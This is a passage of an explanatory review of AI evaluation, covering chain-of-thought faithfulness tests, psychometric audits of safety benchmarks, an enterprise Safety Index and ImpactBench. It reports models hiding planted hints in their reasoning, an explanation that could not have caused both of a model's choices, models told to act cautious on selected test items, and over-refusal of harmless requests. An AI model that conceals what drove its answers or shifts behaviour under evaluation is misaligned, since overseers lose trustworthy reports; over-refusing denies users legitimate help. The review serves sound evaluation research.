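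The model's full reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest of these sets, the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning, so it had little need to reason. Larger models generally depended less on their reasoning. This counts as less faithful under the test, though an explanation produced after the decision can still be accurate.

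This test can contradict the hint test on the same answer. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that had failed to mention a hint and replaced it with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting. In those cases, the model had relied on its reasoning. A hint can lead a model to build a biased argument and then follow it, and cutting the text shows that the argument affected the answer but doesn't identify what biased the argument.

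### Predicting the next answer

Simulatability tests don't need a planted hint. An observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much the explanation helps:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

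If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a gain of 30%. The team used five language models as observers and 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly drawn from real data on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. Most pairs described two cases that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. The 18 models tested came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. All of them gave explanations that helped, with gains of 11% to 37%.

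Although the average doesn't show it, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. The stated principle was clear and consistent with the first answer, but it can't have determined both choices.

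An explanation can help predict a model's behaviour without being faithful, because it can reveal the model's habits without naming the cause of its answer. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, and concluded that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage in a different test. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each model's behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

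### ReFIne: readability and disclosure scored separately

*ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2025) presents a method for training models to give more trustworthy reasoning. The models restate the problem, list the facts, make a plan, work through it, and then assess the result. The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes this way and reports gains of 44.0% in interpretability and 18.8% in faithfulness over models trained on ordinary reasoning. It measured the two properties in different ways.

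For readability, which is part of the interpretability result, the model QwQ-32B judged which of two reasoning texts was easier to follow. It usually chose the ReFIne version, at every model size. This measures only clarity, so a clear explanation could be chosen even if it was invented and didn't reflect what caused the answer.

The team measured disclosure with a hint test. They added a professor's correct answer to the question, kept the cases in which the model's answer changed from wrong to right, and counted how often the model acknowledged the hint.

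| Model size | Competition maths: ReFIne / ordinary | Graduate science: ReFIne / ordinary | School maths: ReFIne / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 73% / 48% | 86% / 79% | 75% / 64% |
| 4 billion | 96% / 49% | 91% / 80% | 98% / 72% |
| 8 billion | 96% / 66% | 86% / 82% | 97% / 89% |

Disclosure improved in every cell, but by between 4 and 47 percentage points, so a buyer can't infer from a clear preference for the format how much more the model discloses. Some of the improvement may also come from the model mentioning hints it didn't rely on. Sun, Yan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the list of facts, which encourages the model to write down everything in the prompt, including the hint. A model that copied out every hint would get a perfect disclosure score even if its explanations never showed which hints affected its answers.

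In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use a score that penalizes a model for blaming the hint every time. A second model reads the reasoning and judges whether the hint changed the answer. The score is √(recall × specificity), where recall is the share of influenced answers the second model identifies and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly labels as uninfluenced. Always blaming the hint would give 100% recall but 0% specificity, so the score would be 0.

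ReFIne also measures faithfulness by checking whether the reasoning follows the model's own stated facts and plan. QwQ-32B judged that it did in at least 89% of cases in every comparison. This check compares one text with another, so it can't show whether either reflects what caused the answer.

### The missing ground truth

The main difficulty for all these metrics is that nobody knows the true cause of an ordinary answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) describes this ground truth as inaccessible. The hint test avoids this problem because the evaluator planted the cause and can remove it. But a professor's opinion attached to an exam question has little in common with a long claim file, where a date, a phrase or the order of the documents might change the decision.

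Success with planted hints may not carry over to more varied changes to a question. Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning from which an observer could predict their other answers. The observer's score rose by 35 points on planted hints, but by only 2 on the more varied changes. Mayne and colleagues add that the hint test becomes less informative as models improve. If a hint changes only 2% of 500 answers, the evaluator has ten cases from which to estimate a rate, and several of those may be due to chance.

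The hint test, which plants a known influence, can at least detect failure. If a model conceals that influence in 30% of cases, readers can't rely on it to report what influenced its answers. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because the model may disclose obvious hints and omit subtle ones. A taxonomy can therefore include the test as a check for one kind of failure, as long as readers don't take a score of 90% to mean that 90% of the model's explanations are true.

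Evaluators can also look for the causes of a model's behaviour after it occurs in ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in real conversations and edits the prompt to see what changes it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused it. An investigation costs about $1 to $2 when a leading model runs it. The insurer could do something similar by adding the missing receipt to a rejected claim, or deleting the note about the customer, and running the agent several times on each version. This method works only for causes that someone thinks of and can edit without changing much else.

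### Looking inside the model

Methods based on a model's internals try to observe what caused an answer instead of relying on the model's explanation. They examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Some tools translate activations into words or a list of active concepts. Others change the activations, for instance by copying them from one run into another to see whether the answer changes, which is called activation patching. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used activation patching to score explanations. Explanations that a model judge rated as more plausible tended to score higher, but the sample was too small to show that plausibility can stand in for faithfulness.

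Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools of the first kind. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with a tool. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had an effect.

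The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. The hidden item stood out because it appeared nowhere in the prompt. An ordinary cause is in the prompt, along with many other things the model represents, so finding it inside the model doesn't show that it affected the model's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that intervene on the model, because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result Claude had to predict. Interventions may therefore do better, but they require access to the model's internals, which a company that buys a model through an outside service usually doesn't have.

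## Two statistical audits: do safety categories measure separate things?

Many safety benchmarks are hard to tell apart, unlike hint tests, extraction rates and attack success rates, which clearly measure different things. These benchmarks consist of risky requests on topics such as fraud, weapons or harassment, and a model usually passes by declining. If the same models did well on every topic, ten topic scores would contain little more information than one. Two papers investigate this with methods from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and other mental traits. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines how eight benchmarks relate to one another, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether one of them, HarmBench, measures a single tendency.

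### Difficulty, discrimination and ability

A pass rate treats every item as equal. Item response theory, which psychometricians use to design exams, instead describes each item by two numbers and each test-taker by one. An item's difficulty, b, is the level of ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of passing it. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that level. The test-taker's ability is θ. For a language model, "ability" only means a tendency to give the answer that the benchmark rewards, which may be a refusal. In the two-parameter model, the probability that a model passes an item is

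P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose one of the insurer's fraud requests has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, and the newer chatbot model has an ability of 1. The probability that the model declines the request is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. For an older model with an ability of −1, the probability is 12%. If the request had a discrimination of only 0.5, the probabilities would be 62% and 38%, and the models' answers would be much weaker evidence about which one is stricter.

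A program estimates all these numbers together from a table of which models passed which items. The average model's ability is usually near 0, and most models' abilities are between −2 and 2. Because the estimates account for item difficulty, evaluators can compare models that answered different items from the same set.

Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of hidden influences, called factors, that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. If pupils' algebra marks follow their geometry marks, and their French marks follow their Spanish marks, two factors may explain most of the pattern across the four sets of marks. A test's loading on a factor shows how closely its scores follow that factor. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor, and none on any other, should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Researchers look for the smallest number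 of factors that reproduces the observed correlations well. They then name each factor after the tests that load on it, so the names are interpretations.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera and Shah are independent researchers, and their two coauthors work at the UK AI Security Institute. They collected answers from up to 192 models and scored the answers with each benchmark's prescribed judge. They then estimated each model's ability separately for each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores.

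| Benchmark | What it tests | Scorer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Model judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Model trained for the purpose | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Model judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Model judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
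| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Program that compares texts | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context, in health questions | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |

One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The three-factor solution also passed a standard test of fit that the two-factor solution failed, but no solution satisfied another common test. All the checks counted against a single safety ability, though some favoured two factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore regard "at least two" as the firm conclusion and use three as the best description.

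Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (correlation 0.01). Knowing how readily a model refuses harmful requests therefore gives the insurer almost no information about whether it repeats false beliefs. Refusal strictness and contextual harm were more closely related, with a correlation of 0.65.

### Benchmarks in unexpected groups

Do-Not-Answer does not belong with the refusal tests, even though it consists entirely of requests that a responsible model should not follow. The reason is probably its scoring rule. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) counts a response as harmless if it declines, refutes the assumption behind the question, or gives general advice with a suitable disclaimer. Of its 939 questions, 155 concern misinformation, and a model can pass those by correcting a false belief without refusing anything. Correcting false beliefs would also help it on TruthfulQA.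 Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the average correlation between Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA is only moderate, at 0.52.

More surprisingly, AdvBench grouped with a benchmark about health questions, even though AdvBench contains direct harmful requests and HarmBench modeled half of its text items partly on AdvBench. These are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by a search for set phrases. The factor named "contextual harm" may therefore partly reflect which models refuse in words that the search recognizes. If AdvBench moved to the refusal group after a model judge rescored its answers, the scorer would be the likely cause of the separation.

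Other evidence makes such an effect plausible. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) ran the prompts from five safety benchmarks on 13 open models and scored every answer with all five benchmarks' methods. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer labeled about 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer labeled only 12% of the same answers unsafe. Changing the scorer generally altered a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points compared with 9.9. This was true of only 8 of the 13 models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

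### Strict refusal and over-refusal

Ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalizes over-refusal, correlated negatively with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (between −0.67 and −0.77). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, so a high score on both provides little more information than a high score on one.

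Averaging these benchmarks hides the trade-off. Suppose one chatbot refuses 90% of fraudulent requests and answers 50% of harmless questions that mention fraud, while another scores 70% on both. Each averages 70%, although the first would frustrate many more honest customers. Reversing the over-refusal score before averaging produces a more coherent number. With 25 well-chosen items, the correlation with the models' full ranking rose from 0.79 to 0.96. But this number measures strictness, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The insurer needs to see the two results separately.

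The trade-off may not hold for other kinds of request. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions to a health-care robot and on paired harmless ones. The correlation between violations and over-refusals was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Over-refusal averaged only 11.9%, so the harmless instructions were probably easier to recognize as safe than OR-Bench-Hard's, which are meant to look dangerous. A developer may be able to make a model stricter without losing much usefulness when harmful and harmless requests are easy to tell apart, but find it much harder on borderline requests.

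A trade-off can also appear by chance when few models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models recognized harmless records of agents' actions with how well they avoided completing harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 among the first seven models, but +0.02 among 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The finding from 134 models is much less vulnerable to chance, but many of those models come from the same developers and may share training methods, so they provide less evidence than 134 unrelated models would.

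### Short tests and adaptive tests

Item response theory also shows which items are worth running. An item's information about a model is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's probability of passing. For a given discrimination, information is highest when P is 50%. An item with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information at that point but only 0.19 when P is 95%. An item with a discrimination of 0.5 provides at most 0.06. An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, runs the most informative item, updates the estimate and repeats.

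Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items could reproduce the ranking on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94, using 97% to 99% fewer items. They also built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each factor, and tried them on models they had not used to choose the items. The table compares these tests with random selections of the same size.

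| Factor | Ranking: chosen items | Ranking: random items | Score error: chosen items | Score error: random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 | 4.7 pp | 6.2 pp |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 | 4.1 pp | 4.8 pp |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 | 6.5 pp | 6.7 pp |

Random items did surprisingly well, which suggests much of the saving comes from redundancy in the benchmarks. At 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on score error in five of the eight individual benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found equally uneven benefits from adaptive testing across six benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, adaptive testing needed only 6 of 5,694 items to reach a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for random items. On HarmBench, random items did as well as adaptive ones. On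 SafetyBench, random selection reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive testing had not reached it with 3,000.

A short test that ranks models well overall can still be unsuitable for choosing between two similar ones. With an independent error of 4.7 pp in each model's score, the insurer would need a gap of roughly 13 pp to be confident that one was stricter. A ten-item test also leaves most topics untested. It is best used for frequent monitoring during development, with the full benchmark kept for decisions. Spagliardi and colleagues add that estimates of an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the models that answered it, so evaluators may have to re-estimate them as models change.

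The same calculations can flag a model whose pattern of answers is improbable, such as one that fails easy items but passes hard ones, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and instructed them to be extremely cautious, either throughout the test or only on certain items. A check for improbable patterns caught at least 80% of the selective cases under every wording of the instruction, but only 35% of the cases in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary strict one. The check also flagged 10% of normal models. A model trained to evade it might be harder to catch. Related methods can detect that a provider has changed the model behind an interface.

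### Saturation in HELM Safety

Stewart and colleagues, a team from Carnegie Mellon University, Indiana University and Google, asked the narrower question of whether the results of HELM Safety show "harmful refusal", a general tendency to refuse dangerous or prohibited requests. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues launched *HELM Safety*, a Stanford leaderboard, in November 2024 to give developers a standard set of safety tests. It averages five benchmarks into one score. BBQ tests social bias, and the other four contain harmful requests: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and part of XSTest.

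Three of those four datasets were saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, had enough variation for a detailed analysis. The other three may still help identify an unusually weak model, but they add little to a comparison of the models on the leaderboard.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure a benchmark's saturation as e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. The result is near 1 when the gap could easily be noise and near 0 when it is unlikely to be. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they studied were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. Keeping the test items private made little difference, but this finding is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

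Their index depends heavily on an assumption about sample size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of items with its square root. Suppose the best model scores 99% on 400 items and the fifth-best scores 97%. The index is 0.81, or "high", with an effective size of 20, but 0.02, or "low", with all 400 items. The benchmarks kept nearly the same order under either choice, but only 18% kept the same label. Evaluators should therefore be careful about retiring a benchmark because of its label alone.

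A saturated benchmark can also produce a detailed ranking from very few failures. In the data used by Spagliardi and colleagues, 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on AnthropicRedTeam, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A score of 95.7% on the 1,000 items means 43 failures and 99.9% means one, so that difference is probably real. But 99.5% and 99.9% differ by only four answers, and a judge with a 1% error rate would mislabel about ten.

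### How many abilities HarmBench needs

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) sorts 400 text requests by form and by topic. There are 200 standard requests that stand alone, 100 contextual requests that refer to an accompanying text, and 100 requests for copyrighted material. The seven topic categories include cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. Stewart and colleagues analyzed 81 models' answers to 398 of these requests. Two model judges had rated every answer, and the team counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it the top rating.

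If refusing harmful requests is a single tendency, one ability score per model should predict its answers about as well as several scores. The team hid a fifth of the answers, fitted each statistical model to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. They measured error by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the actual outcome. If a prediction gives a pass an 80% chance, the loss is 0.22 when the model passes and 1.61 when it fails. Always predicting HarmBench's average pass rate would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

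| Abilities per model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| One, two-parameter model | 0.470 |
| One, all items equally discriminating | 0.330 |
| One, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten, with no labels on the items | 0.282–0.287 |
| Three, by form of request | 0.258 |
| Seven, by topic | 0.255 |

The fall from 0.470 exaggerates the benefit of adding abilities. The version with equally discriminating items is a special case of the two-parameter model, so a properly fitted two-parameter model should match the answers used for fitting at least as well. The published statistics imply that it matched them much worse, so the fitting procedure probably failed to find a good solution. The fall from 0.322 to 0.258 is a fairer comparison, and it corresponds to a rise from 72% to 77% in the typical probability given to the correct outcome. The improvement appeared in all five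 random splits of the data.

Copyright accounts for much of the separation. The abilities for standard and contextual requests correlated at 0.785 with each other, but at 0.451 and 0.603 with the copyright ability. A model can pass a copyright item because it never memorized the book, even if it has no tendency to refuse. When the team removed these items, two abilities still predicted better than one in every split, but the error fell only from 0.293 to 0.278.

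### Comparing developers at equal ability

The team also checked whether HarmBench's items work the same way for models from different developers. If one ability explains the answers, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with equal ability should have the same chance of passing any given item. If their chances differ, the item shows what psychometricians call differential item functioning. Psychometricians test for this to find exam questions that favour one group of students over another group of equal ability.

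Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by the single HarmBench ability, then compared the two developers' pass rates on each item within each band. They set a threshold by simulating 5,000 sets of results with no difference between the developers, and 13 of the 398 items exceeded it. When they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability, only one item did. When they matched by topic, two did, both about cybercrime.

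Combining different behaviours in one score can produce this pattern. Suppose one developer's models are better at avoiding copyrighted text and another's are better at refusing standard requests, so their total scores are equal. Many copyright items will then seem to favour the first developer. Matching the models on copyright ability removes the apparent bias, but the developers still handle copyright differently, so the team doesn't conclude that the developers are the same. The groups are also small, and models from the same developer are not independent.

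Closed models passed 78% of HarmBench items on average and open-weight models passed 51%, but no item exceeded the threshold in that comparison because the closed models' advantage was spread over the items roughly as their higher ability would predict. The test does not measure which group is safer.

### Can both results stand?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimate a single ability for each model on HarmBench, while Stewart and colleagues conclude that one ability isn't enough. The two teams probably analyzed different parts of the benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept 296 items, of which 196 were standard requests, so one of the benchmark's two groups of 100 items must be missing. It was probably the copyright group, since Mazeika and colleagues designed a separate scoring program for those items. Without the copyright items, Stewart and colleagues' case for more than one ability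 is much weaker.

The two studies also have different purposes. A correlation of 0.785 means that standard and contextual refusal share about 62% of their variance. A single number is therefore a reasonable summary for comparing HarmBench with SORRY-Bench across more than a hundred models. But that number is a poor basis for claiming that a particular model will refuse a request that comes with a long customer file, because the other 38% of the variance is not shared. Both results can be correct, as long as the single ability is not taken as proof of a single cause. The first study did not test whether explaining HarmBench results alone requires more than one ability.

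The number of factors also depends on what researchers include. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, analyzed 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages and 18 harm categories, and found that one factor was enough. The first factor was 7.4 times as strong as the second, well above their cutoff of 3. On a second dataset, the ratio was a borderline 3.3. Every prompt in these datasets tests whether a model will refuse, so the analysis could not have found a separate factor for truthfulness or over-refusal. The 61 "models" were 16 base models under various settings, so they were less diverse than 61 separate models would be.

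Neither audit includes an extraction test, a membership inference test or a test of whether explanations are faithful. Do-Not-Answer has 112 questions about private information, but they contribute to one overall score. The audits therefore provide no evidence on whether privacy or explainability varies separately from refusal, or whether either is a single property. Adding these missing tests could well produce more factors.

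### Topics and the ways models differ

HarmBench's seven topics predicted answers barely better than its three forms of request (0.255 compared with 0.258). A taxonomy that divides refusals by topic, such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, may therefore give a developer seven scores that mostly move together. Dividing them by form is less common in published taxonomies but captures nearly all of the measurable difference.

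Topic labels can also hide disagreement between benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how benchmarks ranked their 13 models in ten harm categories. If "privacy" names one property, a benchmark's privacy ranking should be more similar to another benchmark's privacy ranking than to its own rankings in other categories.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
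|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten categories met this condition, all by small margins. For privacy, the choice of benchmark mattered much more than the shared label. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.29 cannot be distinguished from zero. The researchers matched categories by name, so some of the disagreement may come from prompts that test different things. Results were better for fraud, probably because helping with fraud is easier to define than mishandling a private matter.

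Results differ even more visibly across agent benchmarks. In the study by Wang, Han and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was the best of 18 models at avoiding harmful tasks but the worst at recognizing harmless records, getting only 4% of them right. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) suggests classifying such tests by method as well as by risk. Its method categories include where the pressure to misbehave comes from, how realistic the environment is, and whether the test also measures useful work. Of 40 agent benchmarks, 24 measured only safety.

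These results don't justify replacing topics with statistical factors. Factor analysis detects only differences between the models tested, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to remove items on which every model gave the same result. If every model helped with one kind of fraud, the analysis would exclude those items, even though the insurer would need to know about the failure. Topics also remain useful to lawyers, because different harms fall under different laws.

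A taxonomy can keep its topics and record separately how each metric relates to the others. For example, the entry for SORRY-Bench could include its correlation of 0.89 with HarmBench, the number of models used to calculate it, and the date. A buyer would then know that good results on both are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The entry for OR-Bench-Hard could include its negative correlation with both, to discourage readers from averaging the three into a single safety score.

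## From general scores to known uses: company buyers, classrooms and air traffic control

Evaluators can report refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones separately, but someone choosing one model must still decide how much each result matters. On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched a Safety Index for buyers that combines the two results into one score. The company chose the weights, giving more to refusals of harmful requests (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

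The index has five components: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial. The first four are based on public tests. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to check whether a model's refusals hold up under common attack techniques.

### Five risk areas, two of them tested

The index came out alongside the Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, which Artificial Analysis developed with NVIDIA, Microsoft and two dozen supporting organizations. The taxonomy builds on a white paper about open-weight models that NVIDIA and Microsoft published in October 2026. The table shows examples from each of its five risk areas.

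| Risk area | Included in the index | Planned for later |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive hacking | Malicious tool calls; extraction of safety policies |
| Data protection | – | Disclosure of personal information or training data; model theft |
| Content | Self-harm; child safety; chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons | Non-consensual sexual imagery |
| Human-AI interaction | – | Deception; manipulative design; sycophancy |
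| Bias | – | Profiling of people; marginalization |

For now, Artificial Analysis tests only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias because the right response is often a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. For example, a fixed list of prompts can't easily capture who should receive a customer's diagnosis. This is sensible for a first version, but a buyer could assume the "Safety Index" covers all five areas when it covers parts of two.

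Some of the omitted areas may be easier to test than this suggests. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), from the data company Scale AI, describes a test the company built for profiling, which means sorting people by traits the model guesses, such as religion or national origin. The test pairs each of 260 profiling requests with a lawful version of the same task. For instance, a company may ask a model to rank job candidates by interview score, but not to flag the ones who are probably foreign-born. NVIDIA's model Nemotron 3.5 Bolt declined 8% of the profiling requests at first and 59% after further training, while still completing 99.8% of the lawful tasks. An insurer deciding on claims could use a test like this even if people never agree on a general definition of bias.

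### Different systems on one leaderboard

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their makers' services, which can include filters around the model. It runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. It aims to reproduce what a determined attacker would face, since anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters off.

That makes the ranking useful for judging how much help an attacker could get from each model. It is less useful to the insurer, which would probably add a filter to an open model before connecting it to customers. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the guidance from NVIDIA and Microsoft recommends such controls. A low-scoring open model with a good filter might therefore be safer in use than a commercial model that ranks above it. The unfiltered score is more relevant to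 Scale AI's example of a defence analyst on a closed network, where the model runs without a supplier's filter.

A model's settings can affect safety as much as filters do. The original FORTRESS test has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them, and a lower risk score is better. When Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered without reasoning at length first, Scale AI's training lowered its risk score from 56.4 to 38.1. But with reasoning turned on, the model scored 25.8 even without that training. A company that turned reasoning off to save money could lose more safety than the training had added.

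### What a weight of 0.7 means

Let R be the share of harmful requests a model refuses, C the share of harmless requests it answers, and w the weight on refusals. A weighted average of the two is

score = wR + (1 − w)C

The order of two models can depend entirely on w, as these made-up results show.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score at w = 0.7 | Score at w = 0.9 |
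|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 70% | 89.6 | 95.2 |
| B | 90% | 95% | 91.5 | 90.5 |

The models tie at a weight of about 0.76. A buyer cannot tell from the test results whether to use a higher or lower weight, because that depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage each kind of mistake does.

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 messages that mention fraud, and 100 of the senders want help committing it. Model A would help 2 of those 100 and turn away 2,970 honest customers. Model B would help 10 and turn away 495. Choosing A prevents 8 cases of assisted fraud but wrongly turns away 2,475 more customers, or about 309 for each case prevented. A is the better choice only if helping with one fraud is worse than turning away 309 honest customers. If half of the senders wanted help committing fraud, A would turn away only about 3 more honest customers for each case prevented.

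For the insurer's mix of messages, a weight of 0.7 implies that one assisted fraud is as bad as 231 wrongful refusals, and a weight of 0.9 implies 891. Few buyers would guess these figures from the weight alone. Either figure might be far too low for help with weapons.

Weights also affect whether a change to a model counts as an improvement. The first stage of Scale AI's training cut Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's FORTRESS risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals, so it was an improvement at any weight. Later stages lowered the risk score to 15.3 but raised over-refusal from 8.0% to 12.5%. If a buyer combines those two scores in the same way, the later stages improve the result only when the weight on risk is above 0.45.

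On the day the index came out, NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench, which draws on work by Microsoft and other partners. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report, it contains shared risk definitions, evaluation methods and training techniques. A company can use it to find a model's weaknesses, train the model to correct them and test it again. If the training data resemble the test, however, a better score may not carry over to other requests. Scale AI partly checked this by testing its profiling model on two subjects left out of the training, tenant screening and law enforcement. The model declined 54% of those requests, close to its overall rate of 59%.

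### ImpactBench and the effect of users' ages

A team led by the MIT Media Lab built ImpactBench to measure how a model affects the people who use it for ordinary purposes, which refusal tests reveal little about. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, describes 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Each metric is a behaviour that a judge can observe in a conversation, labelled as desirable or undesirable. The subjects include physical health, careers, relationships and creativity.

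The team simulated 48,540 conversations between ten models and users of different ages and backgrounds. If the team divided them evenly, each model had six conversations per metric. The result on any single metric is therefore very imprecise, with a standard error of about 20 percentage points for a behaviour that appears half the time. Averages over many metrics are more reliable.

A model judge scored the conversations, and the majority view of human experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The judge and the experts would have agreed in about half the cases by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.667 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

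Models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The best and worst models differed by 15.9 percentage points in showing desirable behaviours and by 38.6 in avoiding undesirable ones. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the models' rankings changed with the benchmark, the users' ages and the weights.

Because the gaps are unequal, a simple average gives one component more potential influence on the ranking than the other. With equal weights, avoiding undesirable behaviour can separate two models by up to 19.3 points (0.5 × 38.6), but desirable behaviour by only 8.0. Avoiding undesirable behaviour would need a weight of about 0.29 for both to have the same potential effect. Evaluators who publish weights should therefore also publish the spread of each component.

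Behaviour that helps one user can be unhelpful to another. ImpactBench credits a model for guiding a student towards solving a problem independently, but an accountant who asks for a finished spreadsheet doesn't want guidance on making one. Learning and skill development was the models' weakest area. They showed the desirable behaviours in 45.9% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 16.3%. These results are a serious warning for a school but might not matter to an accounting firm.

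### Adapting trust metrics to a digital textbook

People who know a particular use can help decide what to measure. For *Calibrating Trustworthiness*, Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026) spent a year adapting trust metrics for a digital textbook with a built-in language model. The team included learning engineers (data scientists who build educational software) and invited others to take part. Learning engineers shaped the metrics, not teachers or students.

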